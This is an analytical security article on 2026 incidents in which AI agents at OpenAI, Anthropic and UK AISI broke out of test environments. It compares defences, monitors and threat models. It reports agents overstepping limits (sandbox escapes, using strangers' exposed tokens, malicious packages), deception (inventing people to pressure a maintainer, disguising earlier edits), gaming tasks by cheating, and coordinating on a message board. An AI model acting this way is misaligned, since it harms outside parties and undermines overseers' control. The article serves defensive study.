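A pause within an hour of detection would have been fast enough on 19 July, when the agents read the 956 secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. The same delay would have been too slow for the Amazon intrusion in which an attacker had administrator rights after eight minutes. For attacks that fast, software has to respond before people do, for instance by cutting a pod's network connection, disabling its cloud role and deleting the pod so that the API server rejects its token.

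Automatic revocation can kill an expensive training run over a false alarm, and an attacker who learns what triggers it can use it to cause outages. Some services also keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. On AWS, an administrator can reject all of a role's sessions that began before a certain time, but this also interrupts legitimate programs using the role. Automatic revocation is therefore much easier to accept where each workload has its own identity.

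A sensible compromise is to let software suspend one job immediately and leave wider action to people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that does this in test environments. If a model aggressively probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### What the companies changed

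Hugging Face closed the two flaws in its dataset software and rebuilt the compromised nodes. In addition to the metadata block, it introduced stricter admission controls. These fixes closely match the route the agents took. Hugging Face hasn't said whether it has narrowed the storage driver's role or given its connector separate credentials.

OpenAI made its most drastic changes on 20 July and over the next few days. It required micro virtual machines for all research container workloads, at first denied those workloads any outbound network access, and removed the package server from that environment. It also blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it.

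OpenAI's longer-term plan adds two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. It bars high-risk code from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a cache for workflows that need it. OpenAI is also adding decoys that trigger an alert when an intruder touches them, and it is using its own models to look for weaknesses.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure excludes the time taken to decide on a halt, which was hours on 19 July. Stopping a model's output also doesn't remove anything its agents have already installed elsewhere, such as the pods at Hugging Face that replaced themselves.

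Anthropic made changes after Claude models got into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It moved high-risk internal sandboxes to stronger isolation and is having unreleased models try to break out of them. Much of its wider hardening came earlier, in a company-wide effort that began in April and included blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and retiring some shared internal services. In October 2026, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

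Both companies also found that instructions affect what agents attempt. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to attack the test's infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions from its commercial coding product. Anthropic now advises testers to tell a model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access. Claude had been told it was offline, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it reached were real. Good instructions take almost no effort to add, but they have no effect on an outside attacker.

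### The cost to research

Labs can reasonably object that these limits slow their work. Agents need packages, web pages and large shared datasets, and a blocked connection can hold up an experiment. Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of the effort it began in April. After the July incidents, it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run. A lab that slows down alone may also lose ground to competitors.

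Limits can also make agents behave worse, because an agent that is blocked from what its task requires has a reason to look for a way out of its environment. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's agents was given a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open, and it tried to break into the package server to reach the internet. The unsolved tasks in July's test had a similar effect.

Anthropic asks outside testers to check both the tasks and the sandbox before the real runs begin, by confirming that each challenge is solvable in principle and having the model try to escape under close supervision. These checks take time, but they also improve the research, because an impossible task reveals little about what a model can do.

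Several of the large documented costs also come from emergency work. OpenAI had to stop an entire family of models and rebuild a cluster, which presumably cost more than blocking metadata access in advance would have. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies were slowing some work but neither was stopping. Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August.

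Neither company has published a measurement of how much the permanent controls slow research. Blocking metadata access or protecting a signing key should hardly affect researchers once the change is complete. Cutting off the internet affects them every day, so the objection that controls slow research is a serious one in that case. An approved cache for the jobs that need one seems a fair compromise.

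### How many chains each measure would have cut

Seven intrusions give some basis for comparing the measures: Capital One in 2019, the Microsoft key theft of 2023, the eight-minute takeover of an Amazon account in 2025, the marimo intrusion of May 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, and the separate attacks on OpenAI's package server and its cluster. A "clear cut" means the measure would have removed a step the attackers relied on. A "partial cut" means it would only have limited the damage, or that the published accounts leave its effect uncertain.

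| Measure | Clear cuts | Partial or doubtful cuts | How far tested against AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the permissions a workload needs | 4: Capital One, Amazon account, Hugging Face, OpenAI cluster | 1: marimo | Narrow cloud permissions held at Hugging Face |
| No shared services within reach of untrusted code | 3: Hugging Face, OpenAI package server, OpenAI cluster | None | In use at OpenAI, no published test |
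| Short lifetimes and regular key replacement | 2: Microsoft, Amazon account | 2: Hugging Face, marimo | Recommended only |
| Restricted metadata access, with an identity per workload | 2: Capital One, Hugging Face | None | In use at Hugging Face, no published test |
| An alert that stops the job | 1: OpenAI cluster | 2: Hugging Face, OpenAI package server | OpenAI's estimate from past events |
| Virtual machines, including for shared services | 1: OpenAI cluster | None | Anthropic found no escapes in recent internal evaluations that used its sandbox tools |
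| Signing keys in hardware or a key service | None | 3: Microsoft, Hugging Face, OpenAI package server | Recommended only |
| Admission rules against privileged pods | None | 2: Hugging Face, OpenAI cluster | In use at Hugging Face, no published test |
| Separate credentials per cluster | None | 1: Hugging Face | Recommended only |

The sample has only seven attacks. Three came from OpenAI's agents in the same few weeks and went through the same package server, so the second row would probably rank lower in a broader sample. Hugging Face also couldn't have removed that server, because the decision was OpenAI's. The table doesn't show whether attackers blocked at one step would have found another, as the agents did after OpenAI rebuilt the server.

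Limiting permissions ranks first, but it is the hardest measure for organisations to carry out because they often don't know what a workload will need. A team with a week for this work would do better to start by restricting metadata access, which interrupts two chains and mostly requires a change of settings. Protecting signing keys ranks low because accounts of the thefts leave doubt about how each would have gone with a protected key. Ranking measures by the number of chains they interrupt also ignores how severe each chain was, and the Microsoft theft gave access to essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online.

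## Do AI agents need a threat model of their own?

Most measures that interrupt an escalation chain would also work against a human intruder. A security team might therefore ask why it should think about its own AI agents separately. The argument for doing so has four parts:

1. AI agents run where powerful credentials are within reach.
2. Some of them will use those credentials even though nobody told them to.
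3. Agents search for ways in faster and more widely than people do.
4. An organisation should therefore treat its own agents as possible intruders.

The recommendation at the end depends on the unstated assumption that a separate threat model for agents would change what the organisation does. If its existing defences and habits already cover a misbehaving agent, the separate model only adds paperwork.

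### Access depends on the cluster

Agents could get powerful credentials at Hugging Face and OpenAI, where they became cluster administrators in July 2026. Britain's AISI ran its cyber tests that month in virtual machines isolated from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

If an organisation removes every route from its agents' pods to an administrator credential, the claim about access no longer holds for those agents. It is hard to confirm that no routes remain, and harder to prevent new ones. OpenAI points out that gaps often open through human error, or through several unrelated changes made over days or weeks.

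An agent can also do harm without a powerful credential. Some of AISI's agents used their internet connection to attack strangers.

### What agents have done without instructions

The earliest cases OpenAI has published come from ordinary training runs in May 2026. In the first, the agent attacked the package server because its spreadsheet task was blocked. Four days later, in another run, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. The next day, an agent that needed the same file used a stranger's Hugging Face token, already exposed on the internet, to look for it. Later that month, agents in a separate research workload used six more exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face.

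AISI's test in July produced much more serious behaviour. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total on a security challenge set on two simulated networks. It had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test, a total of 19 times.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made nine of those ten runs, or 21% of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol made the other one, or 3% of its 35 runs. The other five models stayed within bounds in all 44 of their runs.

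In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI noticed on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, because its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

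AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, an error in the task description led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going out of bounds, and AISI hadn't told agents to leave real people alone. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the environment connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. SecurityWeek reports that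 15 outside parties installed the package and that the model used it to get into a security company's systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder behaviour outside those tests. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) gives the example of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, telling a police department that it might have information about a homicide.

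Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. None of these cases was an escalation chain, but getting around a token requirement resembles one on a small scale, because the agent treated an access control as an obstacle to its task.

### How much the test conditions explain

All of the worst behaviour came from agents that someone had asked to hack something, with safeguards off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI found that agents attack infrastructure far less under its commercial software and instructions, which also suggests that the conditions mattered a lot.

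The agents may also have thought that nothing they attacked was real. Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted in AISI's test as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They condensed the record of the worst run, up to the point just before the model submitted its malicious code, into the kind of summary that agents use to keep track of long tasks. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue with simulated tools that could harm nobody, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

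After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still went ahead with the attack in every sample, so a mistaken belief that its targets were simulated can't be the whole explanation. Mythos 5 often stated this belief, but for poor reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file.

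The conditions also explain less than they seem to because agents with their safeguards off, though unlike the products customers use, are quite representative of what runs on a lab's research cluster. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company hadn't extended its production safeguards to all internal evaluations, and that its monitors of models' reasoning weren't running on the ones involved in July. A threat model for a research cluster therefore has to cover agents running without these safeguards.

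The training runs in May also make it hard to treat what happened in July as peculiar to hacking tests, because the behavior seems to have started before the test. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was in training while agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach the internet. In one of the training runs that contributed to that model, agents probed out-of-bounds infrastructure increasingly often, and some of that probing earned rewards.

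The objection is right about severity. The May agents left notes, used exposed tokens and got onto the internet, but OpenAI doesn't report that any of them took over a cluster. The evidence supports the claim that some agents will use credentials without being told to. The rate at which agents with ordinary tasks would escalate to cluster administrator is unknown and may be very low.

### The case that this is ordinary security

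Horatau blames the design of OpenAI's environment, arguing that almost everything OpenAI's report presents as a capability of the model depends on both the model and the environment it ran in. The message board is his best example, since agents can exchange messages through a server they can all write to, whether or not OpenAI intended it. He also points to the signing-key material that OpenAI's cleanup left readable, which a human intruder could have used just as easily.

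SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written while OpenAI was still investigating, called the techniques mundane but the autonomy new. It advised organisations to isolate agents as they would malware under study, with no path to production credentials or the open internet. It also recommended treating OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborated it, since a story about a model hacking another company advertises the model's capabilities.

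That suspicion was fair in July, but Hugging Face's own timeline and the outside investigators' report have since confirmed the main events. The center's other reason for calm has dated too. It noted that the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20% of tasks on tests such as ExploitGym, whereas OpenAI's models had by then produced a correct answer to 700 of its 898 tasks at least once. (That is an easier standard, because it counts success in any of many attempts.)

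The broadest evidence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which sees attacks on many kinds of organisation. In November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agent software. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and the agents' tools had no capabilities that a typical attacker lacked. The agents worked faster, searched exhaustively, learned from failures at once and cost little to run. They were also noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier. It thought established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

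The finding supports the claim that agents search faster and more widely than people. But the NCSC was describing people who point agents at other organisations, so its report is not evidence about whether an organisation's own agents will overstep. The report also cannot include attacks that nobody detected, which would tend to be the quieter ones. The agency's tone had sharpened by December, when NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* described frontier AI progress as changing the risk calculation for every organisation.

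### What has changed

Hugging Face agrees that the weaknesses were ordinary but concludes that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026). An attacker with agents can test more paths and replace failed ones sooner, and defenders have far more evidence to sort through afterwards.

*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made much the same point when launching its annual review. In his view, the danger comes from weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long, not from new kinds of attack. A company could once leave an old key in a forgotten file and probably get away with it. That is now much less likely, though the advice to remove the key hasn't changed.

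The two sides mostly agree up to this point, but they disagree about OpenAI's conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment means that a model reliably acts as its developers and operators intend, including staying within the limits they set. OpenAI identified four failures: agents cheated, persisted with tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted one another's goals.

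An agent was about to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face when it reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents read the same board, called the activity unethical and refused to join in, and a network diagram wouldn't show why they acted differently.

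The agents' persistence was also unlike that of a person weighing effort against reward. Most of them already had the "flag", the data that counts as a task's answer, and some had got it days earlier by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring software would also check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version didn't check, so the extra effort gained them nothing. Defenders therefore can't rely here on the common assumption that an attacker will give up once a target takes more effort than it is worth.

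Horatau is right about the repairs. OpenAI says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules" of intrusion and that least privilege matters as much as ever. But his account explains why the agents could do what they did, not why they tried. A security team needs to know both, because why the agents tried affects what the team looks for and how it reacts.

After responders traced June's suspicious scanning to agents in a test, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop it. They would very likely have disconnected an outside intruder. OpenAI also didn't suspect its own agents when Hugging Face announced the break-in. Treating agents as possible attackers would probably have changed OpenAI's decisions, even with the same technical controls.

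Having a threat model for AI agents doesn't require assuming that every agent is hostile. Banks limit what each employee can do alone without believing that most employees are thieves. The precautions should depend on what an agent can reach, so an agent that sorts text files in a sealed virtual machine needs very few.

### Three attackers on one cluster

In this example, an agent's pod can reach the API server, a shared package service and the instance metadata service, while a connector elsewhere in the cluster holds an administrator credential. The attacker might be an outsider using their own agents, the operator's agent hijacked by a planted document, or the operator's agent exceeding its authority to finish its task without being hijacked. Nobody has tested all three attackers against one cluster, so the entries below are judgements.

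| Defence | Outsider with agents | Hijacked agent | Overstepping agent | Depends on the model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions, separate credentials and no metadata access | Works | Works | Works | No |
| Virtual machines and restricted networks | Works | Works | Works | No |
| Alerts on unusual use of identities | Works | Works | Works | Only in how noisy it is |
| Logins and patches on internet-facing systems | Works | No effect, already inside | No effect, already inside | No |
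| Checks on what the agent reads | No effect | Helps | Helps if another agent's message leads it astray | Partly |
| Monitoring of the agent's reasoning | No effect | Helps | Helps | Yes |
| Instructions to stay in scope | No effect | Weak | Helps | Yes |
| Solvable tasks and a safe way to give up | No effect | No effect | Helps | Yes |
| Alignment training | No effect if the outsider uses another model | Helps somewhat | Helps | Yes |

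The first three defences work against all the attackers because they act on requests, permissions and connections. Under a narrow role, a request for every secret in the cluster fails whether the sender is malicious, deceived or overeager. If an organisation can adopt only a few measures, these are the ones to choose.

Monitoring an agent's reasoning can fail if the agent has persuaded itself that an attack is acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's own incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. In their experiments, the models that carried out attacks explicitly considered real-world harm in only 11 to 57% of cases, depending on the model. A monitor should therefore check an agent's actions as well as its stated reasons.

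The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls controls based on predicting a model's behaviour entirely the wrong approach. The group is right that nobody can list everything a model might try, but instructions that keep most agents within bounds are still worth having, as long as the cluster's safety doesn't depend on them.

### Would better-behaved models reduce the need?

Newer models seem to behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models in their replay of the AISI incident. Six frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, made no attacks.

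XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether the improvement comes from better training or from the model's awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues noticed that Opus 5.5 more often reasoned that someone might be evaluating its alignment, and models that reason this way generally don't attack. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised simulations too readily. If test awareness is the main cause of the improvement, the good results may not carry over to a cluster where the model sees no sign of a test.

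Explicit prohibitions reduce attacks but don't reliably prevent them. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%) rather than in every sample. Operators would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where it might work better.

Even a large improvement in training leaves some failures when a lab runs enough agents. Suppose one run in a hundred goes seriously out of bounds, and better training reduces this to one in ten thousand. A lab with 1,000 runs a day would go from ten such events a day to one every ten days. Its staff could then investigate each one properly, but they would still not want any of those runs to be able to gain cluster administrator access.

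The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) takes nearly the opposite position. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, he argues that better infrastructure won't be enough as models improve unless developers fix training, and that nobody knows how to do that. His argument has force because containment gets harder as models get better at finding unknown flaws, and OpenAI's agents got out through such flaws. A lab that relied on its sandbox alone would depend on its engineers staying ahead of its models.

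Neither alignment nor containment looks good enough to replace the other. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Better behaviour could eventually justify relaxing limits that exist mainly because agents overstep, such as bans on live internet access during ordinary tasks. It wouldn't justify broad service accounts or shared administrator credentials, because an outsider with a stolen token could use those however well the lab's models behaved.
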